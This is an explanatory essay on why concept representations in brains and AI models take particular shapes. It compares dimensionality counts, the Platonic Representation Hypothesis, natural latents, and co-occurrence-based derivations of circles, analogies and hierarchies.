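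Shared variation fell steadily across almost 10,000 dimensions, with no cutoff. It followed a power law, meaning the variance of the *k*th component is proportional to 1/*k* raised to a fixed exponent. The signal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels of the photographs. Different people share at least the first hundred or so of these dimensions. The researchers could not test further because only 766 photographs had been seen by everyone. They had to rotate one person's responses to match another's to detect these shared dimensions, because aligning the brains by anatomy alone revealed only about ten.

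The power law may be weak evidence about vision in particular, because a frontal region outside the visual system showed a similar decline, though with about a tenth of the signal. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) found the power law in most visual areas, with an exponent close to 1, but it fitted several higher-order areas poorly. In those areas, most of the information about the pictures lay in a definite set of directions.

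In *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) applied the same idea to the odd-one-out data. They computed the principal components of the 66-dimensional human space for 720 of the objects. The variances again followed a power law, down to the last component. Gauthaman and Bonner expect the law to continue well beyond 66 dimensions once the model's coordinates no longer have to be sparse and positive, but they haven't yet shown this. In visual cortex, they found about 1,000 reliable dimensions for the same 720 kinds of object.

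### How one set of variances gives several counts

When the variances of components follow a power law, the number of dimensions depends heavily on how they are counted. Suppose 1,000 components have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The variances sum to about 7.49 and their squares to about 1.64, so the participation ratio is 7.49²/1.64, or about 34. The first 34 components hold only about 55% of the variance, and it takes about 470 to reach 90%.

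The exponent matters as much as the rule. Gauthaman and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.6 within individual people, but they caution that the figure depends on how it is estimated. The table compares 1,000 components under each exponent.

| Measure | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance in the first three components | 24% | 66% |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 4.4 |
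| Components needed for 90% | 473 | 23 |
| Components needed for 99% | 928 | about 360 |

If variance falls across successive components as a power law with an exponent of 1.6, the same data could support a paper reporting four dimensions or one reporting a thousand. The first three components would account for a larger share of the variance than Osgood's three factors did.

Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimensionality of visual cortex is "ill-defined", because any estimate will reflect the size of the dataset. This is true of the number of components with some reliable signal, but for the other measures it depends on how fast the variances fall. If they fall as 1/*k*, extending the list from 1,000 components to 10,000 raises the participation ratio from 34 to 58 and the 90% count from about 470 to about 3,760. With an exponent of 1.6, the same extension raises the participation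 ratio only from 4.4 to 4.5 and the 90% count from 23 to 26. In that case, the brain would have a small, stable effective dimension and a very long tail of weak but real distinctions.

### Intrinsic dimension in language models

All these methods count straight directions, so they can overstate the dimension of a curved shape such as the rippling circle of months. Gauthaman and colleagues acknowledge that visual cortex might contain a low-dimensional curved surface, which their linear method would miss.

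*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a language model's representations at each layer lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions, and that this manifold has far fewer dimensions than the representations have coordinates. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) directly tested whether input embeddings lie on such a surface by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance *r* of a given token. On a smooth surface, this count grows as *r* to the power of the intrinsic dimension, so on logarithmic scales it follows a straight line whose slope is that dimension. If the slope changes by more than chance allows, the tokens around that point do not lie on a smooth, gently curving surface.

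They tested four open models, and each had tokens that failed.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that failed | Median dimension, short distances | Median dimension, longer distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about 0.1% of the tokens fail the test, but passing it doesn't show that a token's surroundings are smooth. Many of the failing tokens are fragments of words or can appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities, and that training may cause others. Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens but very different short-range dimensions, so the vocabulary alone cannot explain these dimensions.

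The difference between the last two columns is at least as important as the failures. A low-dimensional surface would produce a similar difference if every coordinate had a little independent noise, because noise dominates over short distances and the surface over longer ones. Robinson and colleagues allowed for this with a second, looser test, in which the slope may fall with distance but not rise. Only 19 tokens failed it in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

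The short-range figures are also fragile. With a dimension of 389, increasing the distance by just 1% would multiply the number of neighbours by about 48, so a tiny range of distances determines the slope. Llemma's median of 4,096 is its full number of coordinates. The test also can't exclude a smooth surface that bends very sharply, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. Some such surface passes through any finite set of points, so the smooth-surface hypothesis excludes nothing unless it limits the bending. The results count against a gently curving surface with the same dimension throughout, at least for the input embeddings of these fairly small, older models. Later layers, where context has changed the representations, would need separate tests, and the usual estimators have the problems there that Schulte and Rügamer identified.

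### Which counts conflict

Osgood's three factors are compatible with the 49 dimensions of objects, because the factors summarise what a broad set of adjectives has in common, while the dimensions describe which objects people treat as alike. A tiger and a tornado could receive similar ratings for evaluation, potency and activity, although nobody would confuse them. Osgood's factors also explain little about red–green, while the odd-one-out data have a separate dimension for red. Kozlowski and colleagues' result is of the same kind as Osgood's. It concerns 28 directions in a space with over a thousand coordinates, and does not establish how many dimensions the model needs for everything else.

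The same method found 49 dimensions with one set of judgements and 66 with three times as many. Both counts are better read as lower limits, so they do not conflict.

The findings in visual cortex conflict with the theory that the brain reduces images to a few dimensions as it processes them, at least in the areas that Gauthaman and colleagues examined. The exceptions reported in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* are mostly in other, higher areas, where the theory may still be partly right.

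Studies also disagree about whether a limited set of dimensions is enough to describe how people represent objects. Hebart and colleagues' model predicted people's odd-one-out choices almost as well as possible with 49 dimensions, while Gauthaman and Bonner found no sign of a limit. Both could be right about their own data. Three objects drawn at random from a set of 1,854 usually differ in obvious ways, so a fine distinction rarely decides which is the odd one out. A model could miss hundreds of such distinctions and lose almost no accuracy. Odd-one-out judgements among very similar objects, such as three kinds of spoon, would be a better test, because the broad dimensions would no longer determine the choice.

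## The view that the structure comes from the world

Photographs, sentences and sound recordings all come from the same world. On this view, if models trained separately on each arrange concepts in the same way, the natural explanation is that each model has recovered some of that world's structure. The structure is simple because the world is simple, at least at the level where concepts are useful.

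The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from a 2024 paper of the same name by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, explains in Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

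Agreement between models is better evidence for this view when the models learned from different data. Two models trained on the same photographs may agree because both have learned the quirks of that collection. That explanation is less plausible if they learned from different photographs, and even less plausible if one learned from photographs and the other from text.

### Three pressures towards one solution

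Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to become more alike as they grow. One is that every task rules out some representations. For the five animals rated earlier, a model that only has to tell which of two animals is larger needs one number for each animal, its size. If it also has to tell which is fiercer, it needs a second number. As tasks and training examples accumulate, fewer representations can handle them all. Language models face a great many tasks because they have to predict the next word in every kind of text.

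This argument applies only to systems that perform many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and Huh and colleagues accept that a specialised system may work best with shortcuts that don't reflect reality. People also choose the tasks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want systems that reason like humans, which could make models converge on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

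Another reason is capacity, since a larger model can compute more functions and the best solution is more likely to be among them. Two small models that can't compute it may learn different approximations. This argument assumes that there is a single best representation, that different training objectives share it, and that training can find it. However, Saxe and colleagues' two networks learned the same task with different hidden representations, so a task can have more than one equally good solution.

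Greater capacity alone could make models less alike, because a large model can fit the same data in more ways than a small one. The third reason is therefore a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency strengthens with size. The bias alone would explain why models agree, but not why what they agree on is true, since two learners with the same bias could agree on a simple falsehood. The world must also be simple, and here Huh and colleagues cite the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's suggestion that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

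*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that all three reasons explain why models would agree more, but not why they agree in the first place. A separate mathematical argument in Huh and colleagues' paper comes closer to explaining that.

### Similarity as PMI in an idealised world

In this argument, the world is a sequence of discrete events. An observation turns each event into a record, such as a pixel colour or a word. The learner receives some pairs of records from events close together in time and other pairs picked at random, and must tell the two kinds apart. This is called contrastive learning.

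A perfect learner would give each pair the correct odds of being a nearby pair. By the rules of probability, the logarithm of those odds is

log odds = PMI(a, b) + log (share of nearby pairs / share of random pairs)

In the earlier example, "January" and "snow" appeared together four times as often as chance predicts. If half the training pairs are nearby ones, the odds for this pair are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, which equals the PMI. If only a fifth are nearby ones, the odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm is 0. Every other pair's score drops by the same 1.39, so the constant depends only on how the researchers mixed the pairs and doesn't change which pairs are more similar.

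The learner scores a pair of items by multiplying the matching coordinates of their representations and adding the results, an operation called the dot product. Training therefore favours an embedding in which the dot product of two items equals their PMI plus a constant.

The last step in the argument connects records to events. If each event always produces the same record, and no two events share a record, then records occur together exactly as often as the events behind them. Words and pixels would then have the same PMI table, and models trained on either would learn the same similarities. The learned points could still differ by a rotation, which leaves every dot product unchanged.

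Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in a standard set of small photographs, and used the resulting PMI values to place the colours in three dimensions. They also placed 20 colour words using the distances between them in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people.

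This result supports the view less than it seems to. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so similar colours would occur together in almost any set of photographs. CIELAB also describes human vision, so a match with it can't show whether the structure comes from the world or from human perception.

### What the derivation assumes

Huh and colleagues present their idealised world as one candidate for what models converge on. It depends on several assumptions.

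| Assumption | What fails without it |
| --- | --- |
| Events are discrete and recur | No event happens twice in exactly the same way, so someone has to decide which events to count as the same |
| An event always produces the same record | People's habits of description affect the PMI table |
| No two events share a record | Each kind of data merges different events, so the tables differ |
| The learner is contrastive, with unlimited data and perfect training | Similarities may not equal PMI |
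| Dot products can reproduce the table | The learner can only approximate it |
| All data record events in the world | Fiction and other invented material also affect the table |

The most important assumption is that no kind of data loses information. As Huh and colleagues note, the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, but a photograph can show this. Suppose the two kinds of apple are equally common, green apples occur with limes three times as often as chance predicts, and red apples occur with limes at the chance rate. A model trained on photographs would learn a PMI with limes of 1.10 for green apples and 0 for red ones. In text that uses only the word "apple", apples occur with limes at twice the chance rate, so the PMI is 0.69. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the difference.

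Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge fully if their data contain different information. For example, words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech. They propose the weaker claim that models will agree up to a limit set by their capacity and by how much information their data share. To test this, they had a language model summarise detailed picture captions at several lengths. Language and vision models aligned more closely on longer captions, as predicted. They add that the limit may not matter much in practice, because CLIP, a model trained to capture only what pictures and captions have in common, does well on many purely visual tasks.

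Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised three of the four authors, gives more weight to the lost information. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in their main experiment contain similar information by design. He argues that most data have features that are hard to translate, which is why people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

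The assumption about dot products is also restrictive. Huh and colleagues prove that dot products can reproduce the table exactly if the world is "sufficiently smooth", meaning that no two different events occur together more often than chance and all such pairs have similar PMIs. With 1,000 events and no pair below half the chance rate, those PMIs would have to lie within about 0.008 of one another, which leaves almost no structure to learn. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed because models can converge without an exact match.

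*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects to the last assumption in the table. "Dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese embeddings, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents. Different languages and kinds of data share this structure, although there are no dragons for it to match.

One reply draws on Huh and colleagues' own paper, which allows an "event" to be anything that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Stories about dragons would then count. But the models would be converging on the statistics of the observations, which is close to the rival view that the structure comes from the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) similarly distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models share a statistical model of whatever generates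 their observations. That reading implies little about what the underlying reality is like.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view by a different route, asking what anyone could learn about a physical system from far away. The *Natural Abstraction* page on LessWrong, the discussion site where most of this work appears, quotes his hypothesis in two parts. First, for most systems, the information that matters at a distance has far fewer dimensions than the system, and these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people typically use. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

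A litre of air, for example, has more than 10²² molecules, each with a position and a velocity. Collisions quickly scramble these details, so almost nothing outside the container depends on them. The air affects other things mostly through its temperature and pressure. Any mind that needs to predict those effects has reason to keep track of these two numbers.

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They argued that the existing theorems didn't prove the main claims, including that different minds learn the same abstractions. They also criticised imprecise definitions and a lack of experiments. The theorems also didn't deal properly with approximation, which any result about real systems needs.

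Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell addressed approximation later that year. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Natural Latents: The Math*, define a natural latent as a latent variable that meets two conditions:

- the parts of the system are independent once you know it;
- you can still recover it, at least approximately, when you leave out any one part.

A coin of unknown bias, tossed 1,000 times, meets both conditions. If every bias is equally likely at first, a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3, so the tosses are correlated. Once you know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, earlier tosses don't help you predict later ones, which satisfies the first condition. If 700 tosses were heads and you leave one toss out, the estimated bias changes from 0.700 to either 0.6997 or 0.7007. This change is far smaller than the uncertainty of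 about 0.014 in an estimate from 1,000 tosses, so the bias also meets the second condition.

The exact proportion of heads is not a natural latent, although it is almost the same number. If exactly 700 of 1,000 tosses were heads, and 699 of the first 999 were, the last must have been heads, so the tosses are not independent given the exact proportion. Its last few digits contain details about individual tosses, which a natural latent has to leave out.

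### Translating between two minds

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter second condition, which requires each part alone to be enough to recover the latent. A single toss can't reveal the bias, so the paper divides the tosses into large batches.

In one argument for this view, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. The two parts are independent given either agent's latent. If Alice's latent can also be recovered from either part alone, Bob's latent must determine Alice's. Otherwise, even given Bob's latent, both parts would share further information about Alice's latent, so they would not be independent.

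Natural latents are also the only ones guaranteed to be recoverable from any latent Bob might choose. Bob could use either whole part as his latent, because the two parts are independent once you know everything about one of them. So Alice's latent must be recoverable from each part alone to have this guarantee.

The result still holds approximately when the second condition holds only approximately. In one example, Wentworth and Lorell take two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin and ask which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of even. The theorem then guarantees that the bias itself determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

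This result answers part of the 2023 critique, but it doesn't prove that minds converge. The theorem shows that Bob's concepts contain enough information to reconstruct Alice's, though Bob may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to use natural latents because they are the smallest summaries that account for the connection between two parts, and a learner with limited capacity needs small summaries. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it. They also note that natural latents don't always exist.

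The agents' predictions also cannot differ freely. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample with two strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's theory a chance of one in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by at most about 50 bits, which is tiny for strings of this length. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, and Bob's is empty. Alice and Bob would settle their disagreement by looking at the strings once, so the counterexample matters most for things that neither agent has observed.

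The theorem also assumes that the agents divide the world into the same parts. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* describes three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same ratio of large to small, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asks whether there is a natural latent for all three. Another reader suggests treating size and flavour as separate variables, which gives a natural latent for size, but admits that a similar trick might find one in almost any set of things. A further reply is that space and time provide a natural division, because sensors can only be in one place at a time. That works better for gases than for doughnuts, because a doughnut's size and flavour are in the same place.

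Ordinary concepts may not fit the definition either. Members of a family resemble each other more than they resemble other people, so individual humans would be independent given the concept "human" only if the concept included facts about every family and subgroup. One reader objects that this is much more than the concept should contain.

Even in the gas example, the abstraction depends on both the world and the observer. If one side of a room starts out warmer and the air then mixes, the molecules retain subtle traces of that history. As the same reader points out, a being with unlimited computing power could detect correlations between distant parts of the room that temperature and pressure don't explain. Those two numbers are a complete summary only for observers who can't follow the molecules, which includes every human and every network anyone has trained.

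### Simple laws and real patterns

Simplicity can lead learners to the truth only if the world has structure that a simple model can capture. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued from physics that it does in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017). A greyscale picture with a million pixels can take 256^1,000,000 forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no network could store a separate answer for each. Lin and colleagues argue that networks succeed because the laws of physics produce only special kinds of data.

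They point to three properties of these laws. The formulas for energy, which determine how probable each state is, are low-order polynomials, usually of order two to four. The laws are local, so things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. The laws are also symmetric; for example, they are the same everywhere.

For example, suppose the logarithm of a picture's probability is a quadratic polynomial in the values of its million pixels. It generally has about 500 billion coefficients, roughly one for each pair of pixels. If only neighbouring pixels interact, about 4 million remain. If the same coefficients also apply across the whole picture, four remain, plus a constant.

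However, simple laws don't guarantee simple concepts. The laws of physics alone don't imply that there are dogs, because which animals exist also depends on a long history of accidents. Lake and colleagues' network of 200 everyday objects had no simple overall shape, even though they all obey the same simple laws. The argument from physics is strongest for quantities such as temperature and position.

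In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an account that also applies to dogs. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them piece by piece, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between groups of ten black dots and ten white dots. Listing the dots takes 1,000 bits, but the rule takes only a few words. If ten dots have the wrong colour, the rule plus a list of the exceptions takes a little over 100 bits, so the pattern is still real. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, the rule saves nothing, so the pattern is no longer real.

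People who think the simple structure comes from the world can answer the suggestion that it comes merely from compression. Random data can't be compressed without loss, so a short description that continues to fit new observations shows something about their source. This reply is weaker when compression discards information. A hidden layer with two units will produce a two-dimensional representation of any data, including noise, so the strength of the reply then depends on how much the representation leaves out.

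Dennett's account doesn't imply that everyone will find the same patterns. Two people can describe the same data differently, one accepting more exceptions in return for a shorter rule, and both patterns can be real. For example, dolphins group with mammals by descent and with fish by habitat. A learner that groups animals only by habitat isn't mistaken about the world, but it won't agree with one that groups them only by descent. Dennett's claim is easier to defend than the Platonic hypothesis or Wentworth's because it supports a correspondence between learned structure and the world without requiring all learners to share one structure.

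### What this view predicts

Some predictions of the Platonic hypothesis don't distinguish it from its rivals. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that models should align better with human brain activity if they are larger, have broader training or handle several kinds of data. But if the structure came from human perception, a model that learned more from human-made data should also become more like a human brain.

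Biased sources offer a clearer test. If structure comes from the training data, models trained on two differently biased collections should each reproduce the bias of their own collection, however large the models are. If it comes from the world, adding more varied sources should bring the models closer to each other and to the facts, including facts that most of the sources get wrong. Huh and colleagues predict that larger models will make fewer false statements if their data are diverse enough and lose little information. They are more cautious about bias, and expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, which is also what we would expect if structure comes from the data.

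If the structure comes from the world, models should also agree where human language and perception have little influence. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently trained models of how atoms interact all organise the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern, despite different designs and training data. Human perception can't easily explain this agreement, but shared training methods might. Such models usually learn from approximate quantum-mechanical calculations, and similar approximations could produce similar structure. Comparing models trained directly on laboratory measurements would be a stronger test.

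Finally, researchers could use natural latents to predict what a network will learn before they train it. They could simulate a physical system, calculate which quantities can be recovered from many separate parts of it, and then look for those quantities in a network trained on the simulation. If Wentworth is right, the network should represent these quantities even if they account for very little of the total variation, whereas a learner that only compresses its data would keep whatever varies most, even if it affects just one part of the system.

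## The view that the structure comes from the statistics of the training data

Huh and colleagues argue that models converge on reality, and their derivation depends on a table of how often things occur together, which a language model can only get from text. Some researchers therefore propose a simpler explanation, that the shapes in a concept space follow mathematically from regularities in the training data, so the model needs no contact with whatever produced those regularities.

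Karkada and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument. They start from the result that word2vec and similar programs learn the strongest patterns in a table whose entries are close to PMI. They then show that the table has a particular symmetry for some sets of words, and use it to derive the shape those words' vectors must form.

### Four seasons by hand

The names of the four seasons illustrate the argument. Suppose each name has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with its opposite.

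| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A pattern in this table is a list of four numbers, one for each season. Multiplying each row of the table by the list, entry by entry, and adding up the products in each row gives four sums. If these sums equal the original list times a single number, the list is an eigenvector of the table. That number is its eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the pattern.

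The list 1, 0, −1, 0 contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying the table by this list gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the winter row, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for summer, and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for autumn. The result is the original list times 0.9. The table has four such patterns.

| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | None |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.9 | Winter against summer |
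| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.9 | Spring against autumn |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.3 | Winter and summer against spring and autumn |

We turn the patterns into coordinates by scaling each one so that the squares of its values add up to 1, then multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we measure positions from the average. The next two put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons therefore lie in order on a circle, a quarter-turn apart.

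The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal. They must be equal because moving every season one place around the cycle leaves the table unchanged but turns the winter–summer pattern into the spring–autumn one. The remaining pattern raises winter and summer 0.27 above the plane of the circle and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The circle still accounts for about 86% of the variance.

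This calculation uses no information about the weather. If the four suits of a pack of cards had the same similarities to one another, they would form the same circle.

The symmetry produces a circle only if similarity also falls with distance. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 0.4 and neighbouring ones 0.1, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circular pair would have eigenvalues of 0.6 each. The main division would then group winter with summer and spring with autumn.

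### Months and years

The same calculation works for the twelve months. In English Wikipedia, the table entry for two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so each row of the month table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. One pair completes a single cycle over the year and arranges the months in a circle. The next pair completes two cycles, the next three, and so on.

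If co-occurrence falls slowly compared with the length of the year, the *n*th pair of components has about 1/*n*² of the strength of the first. A plot of the first two components then shows a circle, and further components add ripples. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates traced the predicted curves.

These strengths follow a power law, even though the date alone determines each word's position. A space can therefore have a long tail of components, like the one Gauthaman and colleagues found in visual cortex, without containing many independent concepts.

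The sequence of historical years doesn't loop, so the waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. The strongest component roughly orders the years from early to late, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together these two components produce an open arch, and weaker components add ripples to it.

Karkada and colleagues predicted these curves by using the Wikipedia counts to estimate the rate at which co-occurrence falls. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched the embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020. The absolute sizes usually didn't match, because the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, when about half of its eigenvalues are negative.

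The curve for years also has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the large number of Wikipedia articles about wartime events, which weakens the rule that only the interval between two years matters.

### Removing the months' connections to one another

The derivation depends on how often months co-occur, but the circle still appears when that information is removed. Karkada and colleagues built a co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, set every entry for a pair of months to zero, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited table. The months kept their correct order around the circle, and the similarities between them closely matched the removed co-occurrences.

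The four seasons show how this is possible. Suppose each season has ten associated words, such as "ski" for winter and "beach" for summer, and any two of the resulting 44 words, including the season names, are as similar as their seasons. The winter–summer pattern then extends over all 44 words and has an eigenvalue of 9.9. Setting the sixteen entries among the season names to zero lowers the eigenvalue only to about 9.8. The names stay on a circle, and their distance from its centre falls from 0.67 to 0.62. With one associated word per season instead of ten, the distance would fall to 0.45.

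Karkada and colleagues give a general version of this explanation. In their model, each seasonal word is most common at one time of year and less common on either side of it. The words otherwise occur independently, so the PMI of two words depends only on the interval between their peaks. The seasonal patterns become stronger in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the months alone supply only 144 PMI values, however large the vocabulary is.

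The number of dimensions also matters. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words reproduces the edited table exactly, including the zeros. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words can keep only the strongest patterns, and the correction needed to reproduce the zeros isn't one of them. Compression thus restores a regularity that the researchers deleted from the data.

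Further tests support the explanation. Karkada and colleagues took a table containing only the months and ten highly seasonal words, and again set the month–month entries to zero. The ten words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. They had chosen the seasonal words for their close association with particular months, which made success more likely. Words picked at random from the whole vocabulary also reduced the error as more were added, but more slowly.

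In this model, the time of year is close to what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent, because seasonal words are roughly independent once you know the time of year, and you can still recover the time of year when the connections among the months are missing.

### The comparison with large models

Large language models, unlike word embeddings, compute a new representation of a word in every context, so the theory might not apply to them. Karkada and colleagues compared its predictions with the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a circle, and the years formed a rippled curve.

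They also tested the 48 contiguous US states. They predicted the strongest patterns by assuming that the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between them. The main components of word embeddings, Gemma and a separate text-embedding model all varied gradually across the map, much as predicted. They chose the calculation's two parameters by eye but report that the predictions barely depend on these values.

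Some of the structure in Gemma's representations comes from how it divides text into tokens. It reads numbers one digit at a time, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar representations. The strongest component of its representations of the states distinguished names with two tokens, such as "West Virginia" and "New York". Karkada and colleagues left this component out of the comparison, which was reasonable for testing whether Gemma represents geography, but geography wasn't the largest difference among the representations.

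Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also doesn't explain how context changes a representation. "May" lies off the circle when it appears alone, because the word has other meanings. After the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards the circle from one layer of the model to the next.

The evidence for large models is that their geometry resembles the predicted one. A stronger test would be to train a large model on text with altered co-occurrences and see whether its geometry changes as predicted. Studies cited by Karkada and colleagues do make the explanation plausible, because they found that language models learned simple statistics, such as those of word pairs, before more complex ones.

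The theory also explains why linear probes can recover years or latitudes from a model. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover a position from the components. In the version for cyclic sequences, the first five pairs of waves account for about 89% of the variation in position. A probe can therefore succeed even if the model has learned only which words occur together.

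### Analogies from independent attributes

Circles and curves come from continuous latent variables, such as time. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to attributes with two values, such as male or female and royal or not royal. In the paper's model, each word is a list of such attributes, and each attribute affects the word's co-occurrences independently of the others.

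For example, suppose that sharing an attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1.5 and that differing on one multiplies it by 0.5. If we ignore age, "prince" is royal and male, so it has these values with four other words.

| Word | Co-occurrence with "prince", relative to chance | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| King | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Queen | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Man | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | −0.29 |
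| Woman | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1.39 |

The PMI with "prince" falls by 1.10 from "king" to "queen", and by the same amount from "man" to "woman". With any female word instead, it would rise by 1.10 in both cases. The difference between "king" and "queen" is therefore the same as between "man" and "woman" throughout the table, so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

This works only because PMI is a logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Without the logarithm, the first difference would be 1.5 and the second 0.5. In a table of plain ratios, the strongest patterns can still represent single attributes, so a small embedding gives good analogies when each attribute has a weak effect. Weaker patterns represent combinations of attributes, such as royal and female together, and including them in the embedding distorts the parallelograms.

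Korchinski and colleagues tested this prediction using Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings built from logarithms performed better than those built from plain ratios. Their accuracy also levelled off as the number of dimensions grew, as predicted.

Analogies are robust for much the same reason as the circle of months. An earlier experiment found that they survive when researchers delete every sentence containing both words of a relevant pair, such as "king" and "queen". In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, many other words have the same attributes, so a few missing pairs hardly affect the strongest patterns. The parallelograms also survived random noise in the table, even when the researchers kept only 15% of the possible words.

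The model's main weakness is that it assumes attributes are independent. In English, for example, most combinations of attributes have no word, and an attribute such as sex matters more for some words than for others. The tests with noise and missing words show that the result holds without perfect independence, but they don't explain why English attributes are independent enough. Korchinski and colleagues took the idea of describing words by lists of attributes from psychological experiments, so their account of the data already draws on how people think about words.

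### Trees from distances in WordNet

Trees have a similar explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in WordNet's hierarchy. "Bird" and "fish", for instance, are two steps apart, one up to "animal" and one down. On average, words closer in the hierarchy occur together more often.

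One of their examples is a hierarchy of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". In their fitted curve, a word has a value of 1.97 with itself, and each step through the hierarchy multiplies the value by about 0.29, so "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, have a value of 0.17.

These numbers determine the strength of each division. The contrast between "bird" and "fish" has an eigenvalue of 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, as does the contrast between "flower" and "tree". The contrast between the three plant words and the three animal words has a larger eigenvalue, 2.71, because it combines differences across six words. An embedding with few dimensions will therefore separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish.

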